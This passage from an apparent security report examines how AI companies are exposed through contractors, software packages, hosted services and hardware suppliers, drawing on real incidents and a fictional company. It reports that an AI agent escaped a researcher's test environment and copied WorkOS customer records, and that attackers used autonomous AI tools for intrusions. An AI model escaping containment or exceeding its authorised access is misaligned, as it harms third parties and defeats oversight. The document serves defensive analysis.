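| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form, ordinary secrecy agreement, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
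| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also has interviews, with referees questioned too, and gives notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Also accepts restrictions after leaving and intensive monitoring; may enter the most secure areas without an escort |

SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of model weights. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Even people at SenL-5 may not be alone in the most secure areas, and two people must approve operations on the weights. Visitors from suppliers need an escort at all times.

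Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, but admit that private vetting has limits. A company has to rely on public records, the applicant's answers on a form, and referees who may refuse to talk, while a government investigator can search intelligence files and question people under legal penalty. Governments could help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. In the meantime, the draft relies on two-person rules to compensate for people the vetting misses.

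The levels fit data contractors badly because they are based on access to models and infrastructure. A grader who knows the subjects and grading rules of the next release but never touches the weights would probably get the lowest level. Raising that grader to SenL-3 would add the duty to report foreign contacts, which is directly relevant to approaches through consulting. It would also add limits on second jobs, which is a problem because grading is itself a second job for most graders. The disclosure form is modelled on the one for American security clearances, which runs to more than a hundred pages, and few people will fill in anything like it for three weeks of part-time work. Halden would do better to write a separate level for graders, with a short form, an identity check and the duty to report approaches.

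### Should nationality count?

The NIST text on which the SL5 draft builds lists citizenship and nationality among its screening criteria for outside developers. One argument for using them is that some governments can legally order their citizens to help with intelligence work, and can threaten relatives at home, so even an honest person may come under pressure that others would not face.

The objection is that this treats many people as suspects because of where they were born. American law generally forbids employers to reject applicants because of their national origin, and in many cases their citizenship, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 the Justice Department warned employers that export controls don't in themselves justify hiring only citizens. The year before, the department had ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage,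 after critics said it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent.

Nationality is also a poor filter. Suppose that among 50,000 graders there are ten spies, and that 5,000 of the graders hold the passport of a hostile state. Even if half of the spies were among those 5,000, a ban would exclude 999 innocent people for each spy it stopped, and the other five spies would keep working. The hostile service could then recruit people with other passports. North Korea's workers already pose as Americans when they apply, so a rule favouring Americans would help them.

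Where export law requires a nationality check, the company can limit the check to the data the law covers. For everything else, it can ask all applicants the same questions about undisclosed employers, payments from governments, and anyone who could pressure them. It can also set rules about where contractors work and whose equipment they use, since a government can more easily seize a laptop on its own territory. Applicants should see any finding against them and have a chance to answer it.

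These alternatives take longer than checking a passport and are still partly unfair. A question about relatives abroad will count against immigrants more often than others, and a rule about location excludes people who can't move. Splitting the work is fairer to these workers, because a government has little reason to threaten the family of a grader who sees only one small part of a project.

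## Software packages and online services

AI companies build their programs largely from code written by others and keep much of their work on computers run by other companies. An attacker can add malicious code to a *package*, a bundle of ready-made code that developers install, that collects the access keys on each machine where the package is installed. An attacker can also break into a hosted service that stores keys or records for many customers. Most packages are free, so the AI company has no contract with their authors and can't demand an audit or a breach notice.

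### The poisoned LiteLLM package

Python developers get most of their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript developers get theirs from npm. A single command fetches a package and its *dependencies*, the other packages it needs. If the developer hasn't specified a version, the command usually fetches the newest one. Build systems, which assemble and test a company's software, may run these commands hundreds of times a day with nobody watching.

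Attackers stole the keys for publishing LiteLLM, the program through which criminals reached Mercor, by way of a compromised security tool. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, a program that scans code for known flaws, without pinning it to a specific version. In March 2026 it ran a compromised copy. Every stage of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read the publishing keys, which were stored in environment variables, settings where programs often keep passwords and keys. The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean, so checking it would not have revealed the attack.

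The first malicious version, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and the second, 1.82.8, followed soon after. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud login details, database passwords, environment variables and the keys that administrators use to connect to other machines. It sent what it found to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 also installed a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code could steal keys from a machine even if nobody on it used LiteLLM.

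LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more believable because people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, counting all versions, so 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 downloads. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed it before 16:00 UTC that day to investigate, so a company checking its own records should not rely on either figure.

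A few hours were enough because many machines fetch the newest version automatically. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations did not specify a version. The code could copy the keys within moments, and stolen keys work until somebody replaces them, even after the package is removed.

The exposure could easily have lasted longer if the malware had not had a bug. People noticed it because the bug made it start endless copies of itself and crash the machine, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, found that it also tried to spread through clusters of servers, as described in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

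TeamPCP, the group blamed for the attack, used each theft to prepare the next. According to a Wired description quoted in *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026), the group plants malicious code in a tool that programmers use, steals the publishing keys of programmers who install it, and then does the same to their tools. In August 2026 Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences over their alleged roles in the group. *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, some of the affected businesses later faced extortion.

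LiteLLM lost control of its releases again in October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to May 27, when a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool went into a public code repository. The company quickly removed the file and noted that the key needed cancelling, but nobody cancelled it. On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a *token*, which, like an API key, lets a program act for someone without a password. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and gave full control over all of that code.

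With that control, the attacker used LiteLLM's official release system to publish malicious code as version 1.107.0 on October 21. It stayed on PyPI for less than two hours. The security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could be used to run.

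### North Korean attacks and OpenAI's response

Axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests, has more than 100 million downloads a week. In late March 2026, attackers took over the npm account of one of its lead maintainers and published two malicious versions, which contained a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. CPO Magazine reports that the versions were available for three hours. Security experts attributed the attack to North Korean hackers, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*.

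During that time, an automated job at OpenAI downloaded one of them. The job helped sign the company's Mac applications, including ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. Macs check such signatures to confirm who made a program, so a thief with OpenAI's signing certificate could make malware look like an OpenAI product. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not get the certificate, partly because of the order of the job's steps.

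OpenAI decided to treat the certificate as stolen anyway. It replaced the certificate, published new versions of the applications and gave Mac users until May 8 to install them. It did not cancel the old certificate at once, because that could have stopped people from opening genuine copies for the first time. Meanwhile, it worked with Apple to block approval of any new software signed with the old certificate. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reached user data or changed its software. It blamed two settings in the job, which had requested code by a movable label rather than an exact version and had set no minimum age for new packages.

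Six weeks after the Axios attack, OpenAI had to do much of this again. Malware in TanStack, another set of JavaScript packages, had infected two employees' computers and copied a limited number of login details from code repositories the employees could open. The repositories also held signing certificates, so Mac users had to update again by June 12. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that after the Axios attack, the company had started to introduce a minimum age for packages but had not yet applied the setting to those two computers.

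CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that STARDUST CHOLLIMA, a group it links to North Korea, had put a malicious package into 131 packages, all part of Mastra, a single toolkit for building AI agents. In the same report, CrowdStrike described criminal activity on a larger scale, with one group compromising more than 300 dependencies in a single day. CrowdStrike didn't say in its announcement what STARDUST CHOLLIMA wanted from Mastra's users, but the target is worrying for AI companies because their developers are among the people most likely to install a toolkit for AI agents.

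### Hosted services that hold many customers' keys

The best-known theft of this kind was at Drift, a chat tool for company websites owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records, and Drift held a token for each connection. An intruder had access to Salesloft's code repositories between March and June 2025, and later entered Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens.

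From August 8 to August 18, 2025, the intruder used them to export customers' Salesforce records, then searched the records for passwords and cloud keys. Google estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, found 104 of its keys in the stolen material. It warned its customers to treat anything they had sent in a support ticket, including passwords, as compromised.

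In the autumn of 2026, attackers targeted companies that run other firms' software. Northflank, a hosting platform, told customers on October 30 to assume that intruders had decrypted all their environment variables. Customers soon found strangers using their AI keys. At the end of October, Northflank had not disclosed how the intruders got in or how many customers they had reached, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). Two days after Northflank's warning, Allam's *Security Disclosure* (2026) announced that an attacker had read the environment variables of some customers of Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for software companies. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) reports that Wiz counted at least nine such platforms attacked in October.

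Railway, another hosting platform, has published the most detailed account. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) states that an attacker used an unknown flaw on October 20 to read files outside a customer's build area and found a key there. Railway had intended the key only for finishing builds, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it. The attacker eventually decrypted variables from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces, 1.85% of the total. Railway thinks the attacker wanted AI keys to sell to people who query models to copy their abilities. Railway's first notice, *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), states that the company had already asked AI providers to cancel the keys, which protected customers who had not yet read the warning.

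An intruder stole records, rather than keys, from WorkOS, which sells sign-in software. The records were in an internal tool that sales staff used, which combined customer details with excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack messages. By mistake, the tool was open to the internet and accepted a weak password meant for testing. The intruder first got in on October 25 and copied records in bulk on October 30.

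WorkOS announced the breach on November 2. Four days later, its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) revealed that the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a test environment while a security researcher was evaluating its hacking ability. The researcher came forward with evidence that matched WorkOS's logs, and promised that the data had been deleted and never shared.

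### Who was behind the attacks

Only the Axios and Mastra attacks have been attributed to a state.

| Responsible | Incidents |
|---|---|
| North Korea-linked hackers | Axios, Mastra |
| Criminals (TeamPCP) | LiteLLM in March 2026 |
| Unidentified, with signs of a trade in AI access | LiteLLM in October 2026, Railway, Northflank |
| Unidentified | Salesloft Drift, TanStack, Trigger.dev |
| A researcher's AI agent, by accident | WorkOS |

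The "signs" in the third row are what the attackers did with the keys or, in Railway's case, what the company believes they planned. Martin notes that testing stolen logins for access to AI models is typical of criminals who run models at the victim's expense. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes the same practice.

TanStack is in the fourth row, although OpenAI linked that attack to a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud and Krebs describes Shai-Hulud as TeamPCP's self-spreading malware. The source code of one version appeared online in May, the month of the attack, so other hackers may have used it.

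An analyst who relied only on the tool used in the WorkOS incident might well have blamed China for a researcher's mistake. The escaped agent ran on ARTEX, a framework for automated hacking, and Wiz thought that Railway's attacker used something similar. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), linked to CrowdStrike research on the use of ARTEX by VAPOR PANDA, and CrowdStrike gives names ending in "PANDA" to China-linked groups.

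Silk Typhoon's use of stolen API keys shows that spies already reach their targets through suppliers, though none of the accounts establishes that an intruder was looking for an AI developer's plans.

### What records reveal without any passwords

Ordinary records, like passwords, can be useful to a spy, though companies often reassure customers after a breach that no passwords leaked. The examples below show what an outsider could learn about Halden, a fictional company.

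| Record | Example | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Support ticket | "Sign-in fails for 300 new accounts at the Ohio office" | A large new team and its location |
| Chat log | "Legal wants the medical answers fixed before October" | A planned subject, a problem with it and a deadline |
| Code repository | A settings file that divides a training job among 16,000 chips | Approximate size of the next training run |
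| Usage statistics | Monitored machines rise from 2,000 to 14,000 in a week | A new group of machines has started work |

Support tickets often contain a lot of detail because support staff ask for it. A customer who reports a fault will usually attach an error log, which may list software versions, internal addresses and machine names. Many companies include a machine's site and purpose in its name, so one log can reveal part of the network's layout.

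Chat logs also show what people are unsure about, which a finished document leaves out. A spy who reads the discussion behind a plan learns what Halden intends to do, which alternatives it rejected, and who objected.

Code repositories keep old versions, so a settings file that someone deleted last year may still be there. An attacker can also study the code to find a way into the systems that run it. At Railway, the attacker copied the company's own code early on, and Cooper and colleagues believe this let the attacker's AI agents find further flaws much faster.

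Companies freely share usage statistics, which look the most harmless, with firms that measure how people use a website or application, such as Mixpanel (a later section describes the leak there). A single figure rarely reveals much, but a year of weekly figures shows when Halden hires, when it is testing something and which of its products are failing. The records exposed at WorkOS included statistics about customers' use of its products and the state of their connections to it.

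Details from real conversations also help an attacker write a convincing email. WorkOS warned customers to verify unexpected requests, even those that mentioned a real colleague or an earlier support case.

### Protecting against malicious packages

A company starting from nothing can sensibly adopt the measures below in the order listed, because the early ones are cheap and would have prevented the most damage in the cases above.

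Developers should **fix the exact version** of every package, including dependencies, and list its *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. Users of LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image escaped the March attack because the image used fixed versions. If LiteLLM had also fixed its version of Trivy, it would probably have kept its publishing keys.

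Companies need to record a file's hash as well as its version number, because attackers can replace the files of an existing release. On October 19, 2026, attackers replaced the download files and published hashes for five existing releases of a tool from the cloud company OVHcloud. Heaton (2026) reports in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* that people who installed the tool through Homebrew, a package installer, were safe because Homebrew had recorded the original hash. Fixing versions doesn't help a developer who chooses a malicious version while it is the newest, so companies also need to wait before adopting new releases.

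**Companies should wait before adopting new releases.** PyPI gives a three-day wait as an example. Waiting even one day would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases and the malicious Axios versions, since all of them disappeared within hours. OpenAI's experience with TanStack shows that the setting that enforces the wait has to be on every computer.

Waiting to install new packages works only if someone else finds the malware first. Outside researchers scan new packages on PyPI, so even if most companies wait, finding malware doesn't depend entirely on the users who install it early. But malware that did nothing for a week, like the delayed BRICKSTORM backdoor, would get past a three-day wait.

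**Companies can install packages from an internal mirror**, a company server that holds approved copies, instead of from PyPI or npm. The mirror applies the version rules and the waiting period in one place, so it would have protected the two OpenAI computers even with their old settings, as long as they could not reach npm directly. It also helps slightly against spying, because the operators of the public index can no longer see which packages the company's machines request.

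Someone has to maintain the mirror, though, and a researcher who wants a package that came out this morning will look for a way around it. Halden could let researchers try new packages on a separate machine with no keys or confidential files. Very few people should be able to add packages to the mirror, because an intruder with that access would reach the whole company.

**Isolated build machines without long-lived keys.** Each stage of a build should run on a fresh machine that has only the keys for that stage. The compromised scanner at LiteLLM would then have found no publishing keys. After the attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to separate tests, security scans and publishing. OpenAI could sign its applications on a machine that downloads no packages.

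Build keys should also expire quickly, like contractors' keys. PyPI offers "Trusted Publishers", which replaces a permanent publishing key with a short-lived token for each release. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes attackers who used hijacked GitHub accounts to add a script that stole keys from build systems, then quickly removed it. A company could easily miss such a theft and leave its keys unchanged, but short-lived keys would still expire. Isolated builds don't protect developers' own laptops, which also run packages and often hold keys.

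**Verifying signed provenance.** *Provenance* is a record of where a package came from, such as the source code and build system that produced it. The build system signs the record, and the customer's software checks it before installing the package. If LiteLLM had published such records in March, the malicious versions would have failed the check because the attackers bypassed its build system.

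A provenance check would not have caught the malicious version of LiteLLM in October, because LiteLLM's own system built and signed it, as KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) stresses. Provenance can show that a package came from the usual place, but not that the people using the build system were authorised or that the code is safe.

**Companies should keep a software bill of materials**, a list of every component in a program, including the dependencies of its dependencies. A company can use the list to check quickly whether it was affected, though the list would not have stopped any of these thefts. LiteLLM warned in March that some people had received it through other packages, such as toolkits for AI agents, without choosing it. A company with a complete list can find every program that contains LiteLLM with one search. In October, a company would have had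 about four and a half hours to replace its keys before the attacker began trying stolen ones.

AI companies can also ask their main suppliers for such lists. Some will reasonably refuse, because the list would show an attacker which known flaws to try.

### Limiting what a hosted service can lose

Many of the tokens in these cases allowed far more access than their tasks required. Defang, a service that installs customers' software on cloud platforms, had a small testing application that could also change Defang's deployment settings. Defang (2026) reports that on November 12, 2026, an attacker acting as that application got the company's production keys and downloaded its main database. If the application had only been able to read test code, the attacker would have needed another way to get the keys and the database.

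Tokens also need an expiry date. Heaton reports that Zeabur, a small hosting platform, had administrator tokens that never expired and had not changed since January 2024. Zeabur missed them when it replaced its keys after a breach in August 2026. In October an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million environment variables from 321,810 accounts, and Zeabur is now closing down.

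Suppose Halden's sales team connects a scheduling assistant, made by a small outside firm, to Halden's email and document service. An intruder breaks into the assistant's maker and steals the token that gives the assistant access to that service.

| | Broad token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Read all email, calendars and shared files | See when 12 salespeople are free or busy |
| Where it works | Any computer | Only the assistant's own servers |
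| First attempt | The intruder downloads 40,000 files at 200 a minute, in less than three and a half hours | The service refuses the request and records it |
| What the intruder finds | The launch plan, and a support ticket with the password for a test server | Nothing |
| A month later | The token still works and shows new files | The token expired after an hour |

The broad token also lets the intruder use the password from the support ticket to enter Halden's own network. The cause would be a permission that a salesperson approved in March, but Halden may spend weeks looking for a flaw in the test server instead.

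Even with the narrow token, an intruder who controls the assistant's servers can see when the salespeople are free, because the requests come from an allowed location. If all 12 are busy on October 12, the intruder has a small clue to the launch date. The one-hour limit also gives little protection if the intruder steals the longer-lived token that the assistant uses to obtain new ones, as happened with Drift. Restricting where tokens work can stop an intruder who tries to use a stolen one from elsewhere. The identity company Okta said this restriction blocked an attempt to use its stolen Drift token.

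Narrow permissions make tools less useful. Halden's scheduling assistant, for example, could no longer read an email and suggest a meeting. Some services offer only full access or none, so Halden has to decide whether the tool is worth the risk to its files. A scheduling assistant probably isn't worth that risk.

The company should also **send services less data**, so that an intruder who breaks into one finds less to steal. Halden could remove machine names from error logs before attaching them to tickets, forbid passwords in tickets, and ask the service to delete closed tickets after 90 days. It could also turn off usage statistics that it doesn't need. A theft like the one from Drift would then yield fewer working keys. Support would be slower, because staff would sometimes have to ask for details that Halden had removed.

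Finally, the company should **log bulk exports** and limit them. WorkOS had no such limit, and it noticed the intrusion only after the bulk copying had finished, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. With a limit of 500 records an hour, copying 100,000 records would take more than eight days, which would give the security team time to react to an alert. A patient spy could stay below the limit and take only the most interesting records, so the log should also show which records each account opened.

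### When to skip the waiting period

Waiting to install updates protects against malicious releases but also delays security fixes. In the first half of 2026, CrowdStrike observed attacks on flaws for which someone had published a working demonstration, and 88% of those attacks came within 48 hours of publication. Some China-linked groups attacked within 24 hours. A company that always waits three days would often still be exposed when the attacks began.

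The usual solution is to make an exception for security fixes. According to PyPI, Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that update packages automatically, skip the waiting period for these fixes by default. Developers can also skip it manually for a single package. An attacker might disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix, so the exception should depend on a public security notice rather than the release's own description.

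Halden could let a release skip the three-day wait only if a public notice describes the flaw it fixes, Halden uses the affected part of the package, and outsiders can reach that part. An engineer would then compare the new code with the old and test it on an isolated machine. If Halden installs 5,000 new releases a year, 50 qualify, and each review takes two hours, the reviews would take 100 hours a year. If only employees can reach the flawed tool, Halden could usually wait the three days and switch off the affected feature in the meantime.

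Exceptions to security rules become risky when they become routine. Publishing a LiteLLM release used to require approval from a special account tied to a device in the company's office. In the week of the October attack, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to release fixes more often, so any two engineers could publish a new version. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, but that change would have been easier to notice in the logs.

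## Makers of chips, memory and servers

The firms that build an AI company's machines must know what to make, how many, and by when, and some firms need to know years before the machines run.

### What each firm has to know, and when

The main part of an AI server is the *accelerator*, a chip that does the calculations for training and running models. Most AI companies buy or rent accelerators from a chip maker such as Nvidia. Some also design their own with a partner. For example, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing accelerators with Broadcom.

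A *foundry*, such as Taiwan's TSMC, makes chips that other firms design. A packaging firm (sometimes the foundry itself) joins the chip to its memory, and a contract manufacturer such as Foxconn builds the boards and racks.

| Firm | What it must know | Rough time before the machines run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Speed, memory, links between chips, security features, likely volume | 2 to 4 years |
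| Foundry | The finished design; how many wafers to make each month | 1 to 2 years |
| Memory maker | Type and number of memory stacks; delivery months | About a year |
| Packaging firm | How the chip and memory fit together; monthly volume | 6 to 12 months |
| Contract manufacturer | Board and rack drawings, cooling, number of racks | 3 to 9 months |
| Logistics firm | Addresses, dates, serial numbers | Days to weeks |

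These times get longer when factories are full, because buyers reserve capacity earlier. In a shortage, suppliers therefore learn a company's plans sooner.

Memory orders are particularly easy to interpret. An accelerator's memory comes in stacks, and anyone who takes a chip apart can count them. If a memory maker gets an order for 800,000 stacks for a chip that uses eight, it knows that the buyer plans about 100,000 chips, and the delivery months show when they will be ready. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, so a spy has few companies to target.

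How much an order reveals about an AI company depends on who places it. Nvidia orders memory for all its customers, so the memory maker sees the total but not the share that will go to Halden, the fictional AI company from earlier sections. If Halden designs its own accelerator, every order for that chip is Halden's, and the foundry, memory maker and packaging firm can all use those orders to follow its plans. A company may still have good reasons to design its own chip, such as lower costs.

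### The Foxconn breach

In May 2026 Nitrogen, a criminal group that steals companies' files and encrypts their computers, claimed to have taken more than 11 million files, totaling 8 terabytes, from Foxconn. The group said the files included projects for Apple, Nvidia, Google, Dell and Intel (Ticong, 2026, *Hackers Claim 11M Files Stolen From Foxconn, Supplier to Apple and Nvidia*). Foxconn confirmed a cyberattack on some of its North American factories and said they were resuming normal production. It would not say whether the attackers had taken customers' information. No public account links Nitrogen to a state.

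The 8-terabyte figure comes from Nitrogen, although the subheading of *Foxconn Confirms Cyberattack* presents it as fact. The samples the group released are better evidence. AppleInsider examined them and found more than 30 confidential Apple documents that looked genuine, along with documents from almost 30 other companies. The documents vary widely in their value to an intelligence service.

| Files in the samples | Likely value to an intelligence service |
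|---|---|
| Intel instructions for debugging two generations of server boards | Considerable. They cover the boards' security layers, and stay useful while the servers run |
| Nvidia documents on Blackwell boards and GB300 NVL72 compute trays | Moderate. They would help a firm copy the hardware, but so would buying a machine |
| Nvidia documents on the HGX H20 | Almost none for China. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers |
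| A Google test document for a server shelf | Small. It gives a project name and shows that Foxconn works on it |
| Apple server drawings from late 2025 and March 2026 | Small. They are recent, but show brackets, spacers and a chassis |
| Apple rack specifications from 2020 to 2023, and an overview of its Intel-based "Matterhorn" servers | Stale. Apple has probably replaced the servers |
| Specifications of Micron and Samsung memory and a Seagate hard drive | Trivial. These are older parts that many companies buy |
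| A shipping label | Trivial alone, though thousands would show who receives what |

The danger from the Intel documents is limited because an attacker usually needs physical access to the circuit board to use a debugging port. But the documents would help someone who planned to tamper with a server in a warehouse.

AppleInsider's description of the samples mentions no purchase orders, production schedules or lists of delivery addresses, the records that would reveal most about an AI company's plans. The group may still have such records, since criminals choose samples to prove that they have something and may hold back the rest to sell. The stolen material reportedly included financial documents, which might contain order volumes. AppleInsider notes that Apple could face problems if the group also had details of its newer servers, including how many Foxconn had built.

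Damon Small, a board member of the security firm Xcape, went beyond the evidence when he warned that the hackers had "network topology maps" and data centre layouts. The detailed list of files in the same article mentions topology only for I3C and I2C, which connect chips on a circuit board. The warning may rest on a misunderstanding of that term.

The number of stolen files once gave victims some protection. An analyst who spent a minute on each file would need about a hundred working years to get through 11 million. AI models can now do the first sorting. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that some Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI to analyse stolen information, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*. An intelligence service that obtained the Foxconn files could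 use a model to find every document that mentions a delivery date.

### The unconfirmed Luxshare claim

In December 2025, attackers calling themselves RansomHub, the name of a criminal group, claimed to have stolen project files from Luxshare, which assembles products for Apple and supplies Nvidia. TechRadar's *Key Apple, Nvidia, and Tesla supplier sees confidential files allegedly exposed* reports that the files appeared to cover projects from 2019 to 2025 and to include circuit-board designs. Luxshare has not publicly confirmed the theft. RansomHub's website had gone offline in April 2025, so it is somewhat unclear who made the claim.

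If the claim is true, the staff information may be the most useful item for a spy. An intelligence service could use the employees' names, work email addresses, jobs and project specialities to choose whom to approach. China's services would need the leak less than other countries' services would, because Luxshare is a Chinese company and the National Intelligence Law applies to it.

### Trade secrets and espionage in the chip industry

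In the best-documented court case, an equipment supplier benefited from secrets taken from its own customer. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, sells TSMC machines that etch patterns into silicon. Chen Li-ming left TSMC to work for Tokyo Electron. From 2023 to 2025, Chen repeatedly asked engineers still at TSMC for secrets about its advanced manufacturing, including the 2-nanometre process, and photographed those secrets. The aim was to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would choose them for mass production, according to the indictment described in *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026).

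In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison, and three other former TSMC employees to between two and six years. It also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit NT$150 million, about $5 million. The court suspended the company's sentence for three years and ordered it to pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury (謝). The unit said it would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). On July 30 the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen and one of the engineers (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*).

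A fifth defendant, a Tokyo Electron employee, had deleted some of the photographs. The files later reappeared for unknown reasons, and the employee told the company, which told investigators. The employee received a suspended sentence, and an appeal was still pending on July 30.

Prosecutors also found TSMC's secrets on a Tokyo Electron hard drive, but Tokyo Electron said that no confidential data had leaked, according to *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL* (Chen). Both could be true if Tokyo Electron meant that nothing had gone outside the company.

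In June, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that TSMC and Tokyo Electron still had a good supply relationship, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026). Few firms can build the machines TSMC needs, so changing supplier may be impractical even after a conviction.

China does appear in a second Taiwanese case. On July 20, 2026, prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents. According to *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026), they connected the case to a Chinese company that analyses semiconductor materials, and said the case came out of an investigation into an alleged spy network with links to China's military. Chip makers send samples to outside laboratories to find the causes of defects, so a materials-analysis firm could learn a lot about a new process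 from its ordinary work.

South Korea has prosecuted several people for passing memory technology to Chinese firms. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for giving manufacturing secrets to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, and also convicted a former employee of a Samsung supplier. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people with leaking technology for a newer generation of Samsung's memory. Prosecutors said one of the ten had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, which would not appear in a download log. They also said CXMT had obtained SK hynix technology through one of SK hynix's suppliers. In a separate case, courts convicted managers at an equipment supplier to SK hynix of giving SK hynix's processes to Chinese competitors.

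In July 2025 Proofpoint described phishing emails that three groups had sent to Taiwan's chip industry between March and June. The recipients included firms that design, make and test chips, their equipment suppliers, and investment analysts who follow the industry. One group posed as graduate students looking for work and wrote from hacked university accounts. Analysts are a sensible target for a spy who wants order forecasts, because they collect such figures from many companies.

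In November 2026, *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described a campaign in which AI did much of the hacking. People chose the targets, and a modified version of Cairn, a security testing tool, used Chinese AI models to carry out the tasks. The attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and got into or took data from ten, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026).

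One victim was a semiconductor company, where the attackers created administrator accounts on a production system and a token that would let them return. Across the campaign, they mostly got in through basic weaknesses such as default passwords. Unit 42 thinks one person or a small group probably ran all of it, using the AI tools to attack more targets at once. A small maker of server parts can therefore no longer assume that spies lack the time to attack it.

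None of these cases has produced a court finding that a government directed the theft.

| Case | Role of a government |
|---|---|
| TSMC and Tokyo Electron | None alleged. Prosecutors used the National Security Act but described a commercial motive |
| Former TSMC deputy manager | Alleged. Prosecutors traced the case to a network with suspected military links |
| South Korean memory cases | Indirect. Local government money helped to found CXMT, but the main charges concerned industrial secrets, not spying for a state |
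| Phishing of Taiwan's chip industry | Alleged by Proofpoint, which called the groups Chinese state-sponsored |
| Semiconductor company hacked with Cairn | Suspected. Unit 42 had moderate confidence in a link to Chinese intelligence collection, but could not confirm that the government took part |

Most of the stolen material concerned how to make chips. But people who can photograph a foundry's manufacturing secrets may also be able to photograph its production schedule, including AI companies' orders.

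### What delivered machines can reveal

Servers can leak information after delivery too. Most contain a *remote-management controller*, a small separate computer that lets an administrator remotely restart the server or install software, even when the main processor is off. It records the server's serial numbers, temperature and power use. An intruder who can read a few thousand of these controllers can count the servers and see from their power use when a training run starts.

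In June 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in AMI's widely used controller software to skip the login. CISA did not identify the attackers. The usual defence is to connect the controllers to a separate network that only a few administrators can reach, and to change the factory passwords before plugging the machines in.

Many machines also send diagnostic reports to the manufacturer, which uses them to predict failures and settle warranty claims. These reports can show how many machines a site has and how hard they are working. Halden could block the reports and, when something breaks, send the manufacturer a log with sensitive details removed, though repairs would take longer. Parts returned for repair need similar care, because a faulty drive may still hold readable data. Many companies destroy such drives and buy new ones.

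Companies that deliver hardware know where it goes. At the beginning of 2025, the American security company SentinelOne found that intruders had broken into the firm that managed its employees' hardware logistics. Such a firm is likely to know employees' delivery addresses and which computer each one uses. SentinelLABS's *Follow the Smoke* attributes the intrusion with high confidence to hackers linked to China, and counts more than 70 victims of the same operation between July 2024 and March 2025.

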